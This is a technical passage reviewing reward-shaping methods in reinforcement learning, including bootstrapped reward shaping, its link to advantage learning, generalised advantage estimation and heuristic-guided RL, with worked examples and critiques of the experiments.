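The agent receives the bonus for being in a state, and nothing is subtracted when it leaves. With a success rate of 0.8, a weight of 0.6 and no rescaling, waiting there earns 0.48 per step. For γ = 0.99, waiting forever gives a discounted total of 48, compared with a single reward of 1 at the goal. If the same quantity were a potential, waiting would reduce the reward by 0.0048 per step. The counts offer some protection, because an agent that waits until time runs out records another failure and lowers the state's success rate. But this correction comes only after the agent has waited, and neither the fixed-potential theorem nor the dynamic one covers the method. Ma and colleagues argue that the average bonus stays close to the true success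 rate, but that does not establish whether the best policy stays the same.

Compared with ten other algorithms, their method scored best or tied for best on 12 of 14 tasks with very sparse rewards. None of those ten used a learned potential, so the results can't show whether giving up the potential form was worthwhile.

### Judgements from a vision-language model

Müller and Kudenko come closer to testing this because they compare similar learned scores used as a reward and as a potential. In their method, the agent's experience supplies only the images, which the vision-language model compares using a one-sentence description of the task. The potential therefore doesn't depend on observed returns and can guide the agent before it has found any reward.

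Every 4,000 steps, the model compares 20 random pairs of images from the agent's past. A second network learns a score for each image from these comparisons. The potential is 0.9 times the sigmoid of that score, which keeps it below the goal reward of 1.

The judgements were often poor, with accuracy ranging from 48% to 75% across seven robot-arm tasks. Always picking the first image would have scored 49.5%. In four of the tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, whatever it showed. But agents with the learned potential did better than agents with only the sparse task reward in five tasks, and slightly better in the two where accuracy was at chance. When Müller and Kudenko added the scores directly to the task reward, agents did about as well as with the potential in two tasks, but in three others the scores interfered with learning a good policy.

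These results are averages of five runs per task, but they fit the theory. Errors in a potential mostly slow learning, while the same errors in a reward can change what the agent learns to do. Müller and Kudenko caution that the frequent changes to the shaping reward may hinder convergence.

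## The agent's current value estimate as the potential

In the methods described so far, the potential comes from a second source: a model, a coarser table, a record of past returns or a judge of pictures. Bootstrapped reward shaping (BSRS), the method of Adamczyk and colleagues, does without one. The potential of a state is the agent's own current estimate of its value, multiplied by a constant η, the shape scale:

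Φ(s) = ηV(s) = η maxₐ Q(s,a)

The agent uses its current value estimate in place of the ideal potential, V∗. This requires no extra samples or second learner, and it changes only one line of an existing Q-learning program. The designer has to choose only one number, while other methods require a whole function.

### One update

With this potential, the Q-learning target becomes

r + γηV(s') − ηV(s) + γV(s') = r + γ(1 + η)V(s') − ηV(s)

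Both potentials come from the current table, so this is same-version pairing. The value of a terminal state is zero, so the target for the last move of an episode is r − ηV(s).

In the same three-cell corridor, with γ = 0.9, a learning rate of 0.1 and η = 0.5, suppose that partway through learning the cells have values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and that in the second cell forward has a Q-value of 0.4 and back has 0.3. A step forward earns a shaping reward of 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.6 − 0.4) = 0.07. The target is 0.54 + 0.07 = 0.61, so forward's Q-value rises from 0.4 to 0.421, compared with 0.414 without shaping. A step back earns a shaping reward of 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.2 − 0.4) = −0.11. The target is 0.18 − 0.11 = 0.07, so back's Q-value falls from 0.3 to 0.277, compared with 0.288 without shaping.

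For the step forward, shaping makes the change exactly 1 + η = 1.5 times as large. For the step back, the change with shaping is −0.023, whereas 1.5 times the unshaped change would be −0.018. BSRS therefore differs from a higher learning rate by an extra −0.005 on the step back.

### Where the values settle

Adamczyk and colleagues prove that the values converge for a limited range of η. To find where they settle, write V₀ and Q₀ for the optimal values without shaping. Once the values have stopped changing, the best action in each state satisfies

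(1 + η)V(s) = maxₐ [r + γ(1 + η)V(s')], averaged over the possible next states

This is the ordinary equation for V₀ with (1 + η)V in its place. The values therefore settle at

V(s) = V₀(s)/(1 + η)

Φ(s) = ηV₀(s)/(1 + η)

Q(s,a) = Q₀(s,a) − ηV₀(s)/(1 + η)

(The theorem as printed leaves the factor η out of the potential, but the proof has it.)

This potential shrinks the state values but, like any potential, doesn't change the differences in value between actions. With η = 0.5, the value of the second cell settles at 0.6 instead of 0.9. Forward is still 0.171 better than back, but that margin is now 28.5% of the cell's value, up from 19%.

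### What the update amounts to

In TD(0), the one-step update for state values, the change is easy to identify. Adding the shaping reward gives

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γ(1 + η)V(s') − ηV(s) − V(s)]

and taking out a factor of 1 + η turns this into

V(s) ← V(s) + α(1 + η)[r/(1 + η) + γV(s') − V(s)]

As Adamczyk and colleagues point out, using η times the agent's current value estimate as the potential is equivalent to ordinary TD(0) with the learning rate multiplied by 1 + η and the reward divided by 1 + η. With a learning rate of 0.1 and η = 2, the agent makes the same updates as an unshaped one with a learning rate of 0.3 and a third of the reward. In a table that starts at zero, the smaller reward only rescales the values, so the only other effect of the shaping is a higher learning rate.

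Q-learning has one more term, because V(s) is the value of the best action and the agent may have taken another:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α(1 + η){r/(1 + η) + γV(s') − Q(s,a) − c[V(s) − Q(s,a)]}, with c = η/(1 + η)

The last bracket is zero for the greedy action and positive for all others, so the new term lowers every action that the agent currently estimates to be worse.

Adamczyk and colleagues derive the same term for a SARSA-style update with a neural network. They describe it as regularisation of the advantage function, Q(s,a) − V(s). Regularisation normally pulls a quantity towards zero, but for positive η their derivation has the opposite sign. The update follows the gradient that increases the squared advantage, so it further lowers the estimated values of inferior actions.

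### Advantage learning

The term comes from advantage learning, a method Leemon Baird proposed in 1999 for continuous-time tasks, where one short action makes little difference to the outcome. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) gave the method the form now in common use, which subtracts c[V(s) − Q(s,a)] from the ordinary Q-learning target, with 0 ≤ c < 1. The expression in braces above is the same apart from the divided reward, so BSRS is advantage learning with coefficient η/(1 + η), a learning rate of α(1 + η) and a reward of r/(1 + η).

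For a table, the divided reward makes no difference to behaviour. If every entry is multiplied by 1 + η, the result follows advantage learning on the original reward. An agent with BSRS and an agent with advantage learning that both start from zero, explore by the same ε-greedy rule and draw the same random numbers will take the same actions forever. (A softmax rule would tell them apart unless its temperature changed too, because it responds to the size of the differences.)

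The table gives the final values in the second cell of the corridor for η = 0.5, which corresponds to c = 1/3.

| | No shaping | BSRS | Advantage learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Back | 0.729 | 0.429 | 0.6435 |
| Difference | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.2565 |
| Difference as a share of the best value | 19% | 28.5% | 28.5% |

BSRS shrinks the state values without changing the differences between actions, while advantage learning widens those differences and keeps the state values. This also explains how a potential that depends only on the state can disfavor particular actions. It subtracts the same amount from every action's value in a state, so the inferior actions look worse only relative to the smaller values.

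A third line of work arrives at the same update. Kamanchi, Diddigi and Bhatnagar (2019), in *Successive Over-Relaxation Q-Learning*, borrowed a technique for solving equations faster, in which each step deliberately goes past the newly computed value. Their target is

w[r + γV(s')] + (1 − w)V(s)

With w = 1 + η, this is the BSRS target with the reward multiplied by 1 + η, so the two again differ only in units. Baird's original version of advantage learning, which Bellemare and colleagues quote before simplifying it, has the same form. Kamanchi and colleagues tested their method on 100 random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions each, and reported that it learned faster than standard Q-learning. They gave both methods the same learning rates, so the test doesn't show whether the improvement came from over-relaxation itself or just from an effectively higher learning rate.

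The largest w their proof allows depends on how likely each action is to leave the agent where it is. The agent usually doesn't know these probabilities, so *Double Successive Over-Relaxation Q-Learning with an Extension to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has it estimate them from counts and adjust w as it learns. In principle, an agent could choose η in the same way. But the formula uses the smallest of these probabilities, so if any action always moves the agent to another state, w has to be 1 and η 0.

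Adamczyk and colleagues cite neither advantage learning nor over-relaxation, and nobody else seems to have published the connection between these methods and BSRS. The closest published result concerns Munchausen reinforcement learning, in which the agent adds a multiple of the logarithm of its own policy to the reward. For a softmax policy with a low temperature, that logarithm times the temperature is nearly Q(s,a) − V(s). *Enforcing KL Regularization in General Tsallis Entropy Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Learning* (2022) shows that adding this term is equivalent to advantage learning under certain conditions. *Mirror Descent Actor Critic via Bounded Advantage Learning* (2025) makes a similar link and bounds the added term so that it can't lower an action's value without limit. These papers show that rewards computed from the agent's own estimates can produce advantage learning,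 but not that potential-based shaping can.

Adamczyk and colleagues also prove that no fixed potential produces the same updates as BSRS, and conclude that BSRS is a new technique. The proof shows that no choice of starting values is equivalent to BSRS, but BSRS could still be equivalent to a different learning rule.

### Two learning rates in one table

For a Q-learning agent, BSRS differs slightly from a higher learning rate because it raises the update rate only for the action the agent currently prefers. The target contains −ηV(s), and for the preferred action V(s) is that action's own entry, so the entry loses a share α(1 + η) of its old value at each update. For any other action, V(s) comes from a different entry, and the share remains α, as it would without shaping.

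Suppose the near exit of the corridor gives a reward of 0.5 and the far exit gives 1, and an agent in the first cell has settled on the near exit before learning anything about the far one. Exploration then brings the second cell's value to its correct level. After that, every step forward out of the first cell is evidence that forward is better. An unshaped agent with a learning rate of 0.1 changes its preference after 10 such steps. With shaping at η = 0.5, the agent also needs 10. Shaping strengthens the evidence for forward relative to the agent's values, but it also strengthened the earlier penalty on forward for being the inferior action, and the two effects cancel. An unshaped agent with a learning rate of 0.15, the rate at which BSRS updates the preferred action here, needs only 6 steps.

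The slower rate helps when rewards are noisy. A learning rate of 0.15 gives each random outcome 1.5 times the weight that a rate of 0.1 does, so the ranking of two similar actions flips more often by chance. With BSRS, the state values adjust faster than at a rate of 0.1, but the entries for inferior actions are no noisier relative to the differences between actions. Whether this is a good trade depends on whether slow value learning or unreliable comparisons limit the agent more.

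### Why larger differences might help

The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. It can be tiny in tasks with a single distant reward. In an example from *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) with a discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 1 at the goal produces a gap of only 0.0024, compared with 0.0485 for a penalty on every step. A network whose estimates are off by 0.01 can easily rank two actions wrongly if their true values differ by 0.0024. The paper lists less sensitivity to estimation errors and faster convergence among the supposed benefits of a large gap.

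Bellemare and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can eat cake for a reward of 1, with a 50% risk of ending up in a bad state, or abstain. Abstaining is better, but only by a small amount ε, because the ordinary value of eating assumes that the agent eats once and abstains from then on. An agent with an error of ε in its estimates may eat every time, which is much worse. They propose an operator that assumes the agent will repeat its action if it stays in the same state. With γ = 0.9, this widens the gap from ε to 1.8ε. The operator is advantage learning with a coefficient that depends on how likely the action is to leave the state unchanged.

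They tested this operator on the simulated bicycle of Randløv and Alstrøm, where each action lasts a hundredth of a second and a successful ride takes 50,000 steps or more. The values came from a coarse grid with interpolation between its points. Ordinary updates initially led to policies that circled the goal forever, while the new operator soon produced policies that reached it. The states and rewards were the same in both cases, so wider gaps between action values were enough to change the outcome when the values were inaccurate.

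This benefit may not carry over to BSRS, which leaves the gap at its original size. If a network's errors shrink in proportion to the values it has to represent, the gap grows relative to the errors and the ranking becomes more reliable. If the errors stay the same size, the ranking at the end of learning is no more reliable than without shaping. Advantage learning on the original reward would then work better, because it widens the gap itself.

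Widening the gaps also carries a risk, because while the agent prefers the wrong action, the extra term lowers the value of the right one. Bellemare and colleagues prove that with exact updates the best action's value still eventually becomes correct, but their proof doesn't limit how long this may take.

### How much the potential can add

An informed potential gives the agent knowledge that it doesn't have yet. The potential in BSRS contains only what is already in the value table. As long as the agent has found no reward, all entries are zero, and so is every shaping reward. In a corridor of 100 cells, the BSRS agent therefore walks about at random for as long as an unshaped one does. (With a neural network, the starting values are not exactly zero, but they are random and say nothing about the task.)

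After the first success, the target still depends only on the states at either end of a move, so three direct walks to the exit carry the value back three squares, with or without BSRS. A coarse table with cells of ten squares had carried it back 30. BSRS does increase the amount of value that arrives. With a learning rate of 0.1, γ = 0.9 and η = 2, the third square from the exit has an implied value of 0.0219 after three walks, compared with 0.0008 without BSRS. That is 27 times as much, but an unshaped agent with a learning rate of 0.3 also reaches 0.0219.

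With the ideal potential, Φ = V∗, the expected reward after shaping is the optimal advantage, Q∗(s,a) − V∗(s). *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) used exactly this quantity as the reward in 100 different MDPs, and Q-learning was faster with it than with the task reward. An approximation learned from 100,000 error-free comparisons between pieces of behaviour came second. Both rewards relied on prior knowledge from outside the agent about which actions were good. The potential in BSRS also approaches V₀ if η is large, settling at 91% of it with η = 10, but only once the agent has learned the values and no longer needs the help.

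Any benefit of BSRS must therefore come from how the agent uses its estimates, through the learning rate, the scale of the values and the action gap. These factors can matter a great deal in deep reinforcement learning, where a network has to fit noisy, moving targets.

### The Atari test

Adamczyk and colleagues added BSRS to DQN and trained it on 40 Atari games for 10 million steps each. They ran five seeds per game at each of seven values of η (0, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10). They estimate that this took about 1,600 days of computation on a single graphics processor. For each game, they took the non-zero η with the best average score and compared it with η = 0.

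- In 21 games, the score improved by more than 10%.
- In 5 of those games, it more than doubled.
- In 6 games, it got worse.

They report that the median score across all games rose from 45% to 60% of human level. Learning was noticeably faster by about 1.5 million steps, and for several values of η the advantage lasted until the end of training. The best value of η was about 2. Larger values lowered the scores, and negative values did even worse than η = 10.

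Adamczyk and colleagues chose η for each game after the scores were in, which weakens the per-game results. If η made no difference, the seven averages for each game would vary only by luck, and the unshaped agent would come first in one game out of seven. Shaping would then appear to do harm in 5.7 of the 40 games, on average, and they found 6. Luck could also produce many of the moderate gains. If scores vary normally from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 18%, the best of six settings that have no effect beats the baseline by more than 10% in about half of all games. Luck is a less likely explanation for gains above 100%, unless the baseline score in those games was very low.

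Choosing η separately for each game also requires more training. Trying all seven values takes 70 million steps per seed, compared with 10 million for a single run, and the extra steps outnumber those that faster learning saves. Adamczyk and colleagues suggest setting η to zero in the games where shaping does harm, but the user has to run the comparison first to know which games those are.

The comparison that uses one η for all games is better evidence, because luck in individual games tends to average out. Scores that rise up to η = 2 and then fall also look more like a real effect than noise. However, η = 2 was chosen as the best value and evaluated on the same 40 games.

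Bellemare and colleagues had avoided this problem with advantage learning. They chose the coefficient on 5 games, then tested it on 55 others, with ten runs per game and 100 million frames of training. Over all 60 games, advantage learning did significantly better than DQN in 37 and significantly worse in one. The median improvement was 8.4% and the average 27%, so a few games accounted for much of the gain. BSRS contains the same term, so these results are a good reason to expect some benefit from it. They are in one respect stronger evidence than the BSRS experiments, because most of the games were not used to choose the coefficient.

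### Which part of the update helps

The Atari results don't show which component of BSRS produced them, because setting η = 2 triples the agent's learning rate, cuts its reward to a third and gives it an advantage-learning coefficient of 0.67, all at once. The unshaped agent kept its original learning rate and reward scale.

How much the learning rate matters depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the network's weights. In plain gradient descent, a gradient three times as large produces a step three times as large. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so multiplying every gradient by a constant barely changes the steps. Adamczyk and colleagues don't name their optimiser, but they built on Stable-Baselines3, a library whose DQN uses Adam by default. The original DQN used RMSProp, which also divides by the recent size of the gradient,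 so the factor of 1 + η probably had little direct effect with either optimiser.

The smaller reward then becomes more important. Adam moves each weight by a similar amount whatever the scale of the reward, so a network should need fewer steps to reach values a third as large. Dividing the reward by 3 could give an agent the same benefit without shaping. The Atari agents already received rewards clipped to −1, 0 or 1, but nothing suggests that this scale is best for DQN.

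Separating these effects would take three further agents, each with as much tuning as η received:

- DQN with different learning rates
- DQN with the reward divided by different constants
- DQN with advantage learning on the original reward, with coefficients of η/(1 + η)

If the second agent matched BSRS, the improvement would come from the scale of the values. If only the third did, it would come from the action gap. BSRS might also beat all three if the combination works better than its parts. All of them should use settings chosen on one set of games and tested on another.

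Adamczyk and colleagues propose learning η during training or giving each state its own η. If the values are stored in a table, the second option amounts to giving each state its own learning rate, which a designer can also set directly. Each time η changes, the agent would have to relearn the scale of its values unless it rescaled them at the same time. For example, with η = 2, the values settle at a third of V₀, and if η then drops to 1, the implied value of the best action falls from V₀ to two thirds of V₀.

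### Pendulum and other control tasks

A maximum over actions is hard to compute when actions are continuous, such as the force applied to a joint. For these tasks, Adamczyk and colleagues used TD3, which trains one network to choose actions (the actor) and others to estimate their value (the critics). They replaced the maximum in the potential with the estimated value of the action that the actor selects.

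The actor's choice isn't always the action with the highest value by the critic's estimate, so an action in the replay buffer can have a higher estimated value than the actor's choice. Its advantage is then positive, and the extra term raises its value instead of lowering it. The shaping therefore exaggerates differences from the actor's current choice in both directions.

They tested this on Pendulum, where the agent has to swing up a pendulum and keep it upright, with 20,000 training steps. Shaping improved on plain TD3, though the one negative η, −0.5, made performance worse. Performance varied little over a wide range of large η, and each setting had 20 runs, so this result depends less on a lucky choice of η than the per-game Atari scores do. But Pendulum gives an informative reward at every step, so it doesn't have the sparse-reward problem that shaping is meant to solve. The improvement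 fits the view that BSRS changes how fast and at what scale the agent learns, rather than giving it information about distant rewards.

The results on harder tasks were weaker. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best η did slightly better than the baseline, but Adamczyk and colleagues say the difference may not be statistically significant. On Humanoid, which has many more joints, they found no significant improvement for any value of η they tried.

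As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication of these experiments or a comparison of BSRS with advantage learning. Bahrpeyma's survey of August 2026 groups the method with other potentials derived from value estimates and notes that it creates a feedback loop, in which the agent's estimates determine the rewards from which it learns its next estimates.

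## The critic as a potential combined with a shorter horizon

BSRS turns the agent's value estimate into a potential without changing the discount factor. Many policy-gradient agents use their value estimates in much the same way but also lower the discount factor, which shortens the horizon, the number of steps ahead over which rewards count. Potentials cancel only if the agent adds up the shaping rewards with the task's own discount factor. With a lower one, a good value estimate can greatly reduce how much the agent has to learn, but a bad estimate can change which policy it learns.

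### Actor and critic

A policy-gradient agent stores its policy as a function with adjustable parameters, usually a neural network that gives each action a probability. It tries an action, measures how good the outcome was, and makes the action more or less likely accordingly. One measure is the return G that followed the action, but it is noisy because it also depends on chance and on every later action.

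An actor-critic agent therefore trains a second function, the critic, to estimate the value V(s) of each state under the current policy. The policy, or actor, learns from G − V(s), which is positive when the return G is higher than the critic's estimate. Subtracting V(s) reduces the noise without biasing the updates. It lowers the learning signal by the same amount for every action in s, and because the action probabilities sum to 1, the effects of these equal changes cancel on average.

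The agent can also stop after one step and let the critic estimate the rest. Murphy describes an actor that learns from the TD error

δ = r + γV(s') − V(s)

The critic learns from the same δ by ordinary TD learning.

### The TD error as a shaped reward

The TD error is the task reward plus a shaping reward whose potential is V. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) uses this to explain what the critic does for the actor. If the actor adds up all TD errors from state s onward, discounted by γ, the sum telescopes to G − V(s). The critic is then only a baseline, as Canonaco and colleagues found for potentials in general.

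Shaping does change how soon an action's effect appears in the reward. If V is exact, the expected shaped reward on every later step is zero, whatever the agent does now, so the action's whole effect appears in the immediate shaped reward. The later TD errors add only noise, and the actor can ignore them. If V is inexact, the later TD errors also correct the critic's mistakes, and ignoring them biases the actor.

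### Generalised advantage estimation

Schulman and colleagues' method, generalised advantage estimation (GAE), lets the designer choose how much weight the later TD errors get:

A = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

Here λ lies between 0 and 1, and A estimates the advantage of the first action. Schulman and colleagues interpret the formula as shaping the reward with V and then applying a steeper discount, γλ.

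Suppose an episode has two steps, γ = 1, and the only reward is 1 at the end. The critic gives V(s₀) = 0.5 and V(s₁) = 0.9. The TD errors are 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the advantage estimate at s₀ is A = 0.4 + 0.1λ. This is 0.5 at λ = 1, 0.45 at λ = 0.5 and 0.4 at λ = 0.

For a final reward R, the same sum is

A = λR + (1 − λ)V(s₁) − V(s₀)

At λ = 1, V(s₁) drops out and the critic contributes only the baseline V(s₀). A smaller λ replaces part of the observed reward with the critic's prediction. Suppose the final reward is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so the correct value of s₁ is 0.9. The table compares a critic that has this correct value with one that wrongly estimates it as 0.6.

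| λ | Standard deviation of A | Average of A, V(s₁) = 0.9 | Average of A, V(s₁) = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

With the correct critic, lowering λ removes noise without changing the average advantage estimate, but with the wrong critic it also lowers that average. If another action in s₀ ends the episode with a guaranteed reward of 0.7, its estimated advantage is 0.2 at any λ. An agent with the wrong critic and λ below 1/3 then rates this action above the better one, and more episodes don't correct the ranking until the critic improves.

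In Schulman and colleagues' tests, intermediate values of λ usually worked best.

- In balancing a pole on a cart, the policy improved fastest with λ between 0.92 and 0.98 (21 runs).
- For a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk, the best range was 0.96 to 0.99 (9 runs).
- For a four-legged robot, λ = 0.96 did better than λ = 0 or having no critic (5 runs each).
- For a two-legged robot learning to stand up, 0.96 and 1 did about equally well (also 5 runs each).

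They found that λ = 0 led to excessive bias and poor performance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives λ = 0.95 as a common starting point. With γ = 0.99, this shortens the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γλ), from 100 steps to 17. In tasks with a single distant reward, the actor then depends almost entirely on the critic. For example, with γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, a reward 100 steps later has a weight of 0.6%. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), which considers rewards only at the end of a sequence, notes that a smaller λ makes the estimate more sensitive to the critic's errors.

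GAE avoids the pairing problem because the agent computes all TD errors in a batch with one version of the critic. In Schulman and colleagues' algorithm, the agent then updates the policy before the critic. If it updated the critic first and the critic fitted the batch perfectly, every TD error would be zero and the policy wouldn't change. The critic learns from the task reward alone, so its values don't shrink as they do in BSRS.

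### A fixed potential under a short horizon

A designer can also add a fixed potential to the reward of an agent that uses GAE. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) analyses this for navigation with PPO. The policy-invariance theorem concerns the shaping rewards of a whole episode, but PPO learns from individual rewards and their short-horizon sums.

In one example, the potential rises from −1 to 0 as the agent nears the goal, and is 0 wherever an episode ends. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava ends the episode and earns a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same amount whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so lava is never the best choice. But the paper predicts that shaping will cause more deaths early in training, while the policy is still close to random.

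The critic can remove this effect. If it learns from the shaped rewards, its estimates approach V(s) − Φ(s), and the TD error becomes

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ[V(s') − Φ(s')] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s') − V(s)

The potential cancels on every step for any λ, so it can help or mislead the actor only until the critic has learned to predict the shaping rewards.

### Heuristic-guided reinforcement learning

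Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, shorten the horizon of the whole learning problem, including the values the critic learns. Their method, HuRL, starts from a heuristic h(s), a guess at the optimal value of each state. The agent trains on the modified reward

r + (1 − λ)γh(s')

with the discount factor λγ. At λ = 1, this is the original task. At λ = 0, the agent looks one step ahead and leaves everything after that to the heuristic.

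Adding the shaping reward γh(s') − h(s) to r gives HuRL's modified reward plus λγh(s') − h(s), which is a potential-based shaping reward for the discount factor λγ. HuRL therefore has the same best policies as shaping with h and then lowering the discount factor to λγ. If h is the critic's V, the discounted sum of HuRL's modified rewards from state s, minus V(s), is the GAE estimate.

Unlike a critic, the heuristic stays fixed during training. A designer writes it or fits it to earlier data before training starts. Only λ changes, on a schedule that can raise it to 1, which removes the heuristic's influence. The agent stores the original transitions and recalculates their rewards for the current λ.

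In the three-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, the near exit gives a reward of 0.5 and the far exit gives 1, which is worth 0.81 from the first cell. The table shows what an optimal agent for the modified problem would do with each of four heuristics, all of which are 0 at the exits.

| Heuristic | Behaviour from the first cell at λ = 0 | λ needed for the best route |
|---|---|---|
| V∗ | Walks to the far exit | Any |
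| Half of V∗ | Leaves by the near exit | Above 0.48 |
| Zero everywhere | Leaves by the near exit | Above 0.79 |
| V∗, but 1.2 for the first cell | Walks back and forth between the first two cells | Above 0.51 |

With an ordinary fixed potential, Q-learning would eventually find the best route in all four cases. Here more experience doesn't help, because the optimal policy for the modified problem doesn't take that route until λ is high enough.

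### Bias and regret

Cheng and colleagues divide the agent's loss in task value into two parts. The regret is the loss because the agent hasn't fully solved the modified problem. A shorter horizon makes this part easier to reduce with limited experience. The bias is the loss because the agent is solving a modified problem at all. With Ṽ for the optimal value in the modified problem, it is the expected value of

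V∗(s₀) − Ṽ(s₀) + (1 − λ) Σ γᵗ[h(sₜ) − Ṽ(sₜ)]

where the sum runs from t = 1 over the states the agent visits. With half of V∗ and λ = 0, the agent in the corridor takes the near exit. The first difference is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 and the sum is zero, so the bias is 0.31. With the overrated first cell, the first difference is zero but the sum is 0.81, and the agent loses everything it could have earned.

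The sum makes overestimates dangerous because the agent can repeatedly collect an inflated h without earning the task reward it stands for. Cheng and colleagues call a heuristic improvable if every state has an action whose expected r + γh(s') is at least h(s). They prove that an improvable h never exceeds Ṽ, so the sum can't be positive. The exact value function of any policy, even a poor one, is improvable. R-max, by contrast, needs an admissible potential, meaning one that isn't too low in any state.

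A low heuristic can still mislead the agent if it has the wrong shape. In a chain of ten states, Cheng and colleagues compared the values of a random policy with those of a short-sighted one. The short-sighted policy earned more from the starting state, but the agent missed the best policy when it used that policy's values at λ = 0.5. The random policy's values led the agent to the best policy because they rose and fell in the same places as V∗.

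Adding a constant to h in every state changes neither bias nor regret. The sizes of the differences between states still matter, although Cheng and colleagues conclude that only the relative ordering does. In the corridor, setting h to half of V∗ keeps the states in the same order as V∗, but the agent still goes to the wrong exit.

### The HuRL experiments

Cheng and colleagues tested HuRL on five simulated robots, using soft actor-critic (SAC), an actor-critic algorithm that also rewards the policy for staying random. In Sparse Reacher, a robot arm receives a reward of −1 per step until its tip reaches a target. The heuristic was the current reward minus 100 times the distance to the target.

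For the other four tasks, Cheng and colleagues trained SAC for 200 iterations and saved 50 versions of its policy during training. They used these policies to collect about 500,000 transitions and fitted a network to the observed returns. The HuRL agents in these tasks also started from a policy that imitated the same data. After tuning, they ran 30 random seeds. The horizons in the table are 1/(1 − γ) for the original task and 1/(1 − λγ) at the start of HuRL training.

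| Task | γ | Starting λ | Horizon in steps | λ rises to 1? | Result compared with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Reacher | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 → 1.8 | No | Reached the best performance, while SAC struggled |
| Hopper | 0.999 | 0.95 | 1,000 → 20 | No | Much faster |
| HalfCheetah | 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 → 50 | No | Slightly faster |
| Swimmer | 0.999 | 0.95 | 1,000 → 20 | Yes | Faster, but perhaps with a worse final policy |
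| Humanoid | 0.99 | 0.9 | 100 → 9 | Yes | Much faster |

In three of the five tasks, the best schedule kept λ nearly constant. Those agents never returned to the original problem, so their final policies are not guaranteed to be optimal for it.

Two further comparisons suggest that both the heuristic and the shorter horizon mattered. Shortening the horizon with a heuristic of zero did not improve on SAC with the same imitation start. In Hopper, performance dropped when Cheng and colleagues kept the learned heuristic but raised λ above 0.98. But the learned heuristics came from policies that SAC had already trained on the same tasks, so the experiments don't show a saving in total experience.

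SAC performed worse with the same heuristics as ordinary potentials than it did without shaping. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because shaping changes the scale of the values, which SAC is sensitive to, and because the agent still has to learn over the full horizon. In Sparse Reacher, the scale is probably not the main reason, because shaping and HuRL move the values out of their original range, −10 to 0, by similar amounts. For example, an arm that stays 0.2 from the target has a value of 11 with shaping and −19 with HuRL. The comparison also favours HuRL, because Cheng and colleagues tried 120 settings for its schedule but don't describe tuning the potential's size.

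They also tried a more pessimistic heuristic, which gave unfamiliar states the lowest return in the data. It helped slightly in HalfCheetah but did worse than the plain regression in Humanoid and Swimmer. This is consistent with the theory, because the new heuristic wasn't guaranteed to be improvable.

In a second test, they added HuRL to PPO on 16 video games, with 20 runs of 8 million steps per game and the same settings throughout. Scores improved in half of the games and were about equal in most of the others. Because PPO already used GAE with λ = 0.95, HuRL's starting λ of 0.99 shortened the actor's horizon only from 17 steps to 15. It halved the critic's horizon from 100 steps to 50, so any benefit probably came mostly from giving the critic an easier problem.

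### What a shorter horizon costs

Shaping alone preserves the optimal policies but doesn't guarantee that the agent finds one quickly. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* reports that policy-invariant methods often fail in practice when training data are limited. Shortening the horizon gives up policy invariance for faster learning, and how much the agent can lose depends on the quality of the estimate.

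For HuRL, the proof gives a limit. If h is within ε of V∗ in every state, after adding the best constant, the bias is at most

2γ(1 − λ)ε/(1 − γ)

Cheng and colleagues' published bound is looser and leaves a bias of ε even at λ = 1, but an earlier line of their proof simplifies to this one. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the horizon falls from 100 steps to 17 and the bias is at most 9.9ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values can reach 100. An error of 1 in the heuristic then lowers the agent's value by at most 9.9, but an error of 10 raises the bound to 99, which is almost the largest loss possible. Halving 1 − λ halves the bound but lengthens the horizon.

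The agent usually doesn't know ε, so it can't calculate the best λ from this formula. Cheng and colleagues suggest adapting λ to the quality of the heuristic during training. *Improving Offline RL by Blending Heuristics* (Geng, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to agents that learn only from stored data. It replaces part of each bootstrapped value with a value estimated from observed returns, and gives that estimate more weight on trajectories with high returns.

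## How the agent's estimates feed back into its rewards

A fixed potential can be badly wrong without changing the best policy. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, checked this in a task with three states and four different potentials, one of them up to 20 times the size of the task reward. The same policy was optimal every time. (Their numbers imply a non-zero potential at the end of the episode, which the guarantee doesn't allow. It did no harm in these four cases, but with a final potential of −10 the agent would have done better never to finish.)

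When the potential comes from the agent's own estimates, errors in those estimates feed back into its rewards. In Bahrpeyma's survey, more families of methods use the agent's own estimates than any other source, but he found no general result on when this feedback loop is stable.

### Two states that overshoot

The simplest case needs only two states. Suppose A always leads to B and B always leads back to A, with one action in each, no rewards and γ = 0.9. The correct values are both zero. In a synchronous sweep, the agent computes both new values from the old ones. With BSRS and a learning rate of 1, the update for A is

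V(A) ← γ(1 + η)V(B) − ηV(A)

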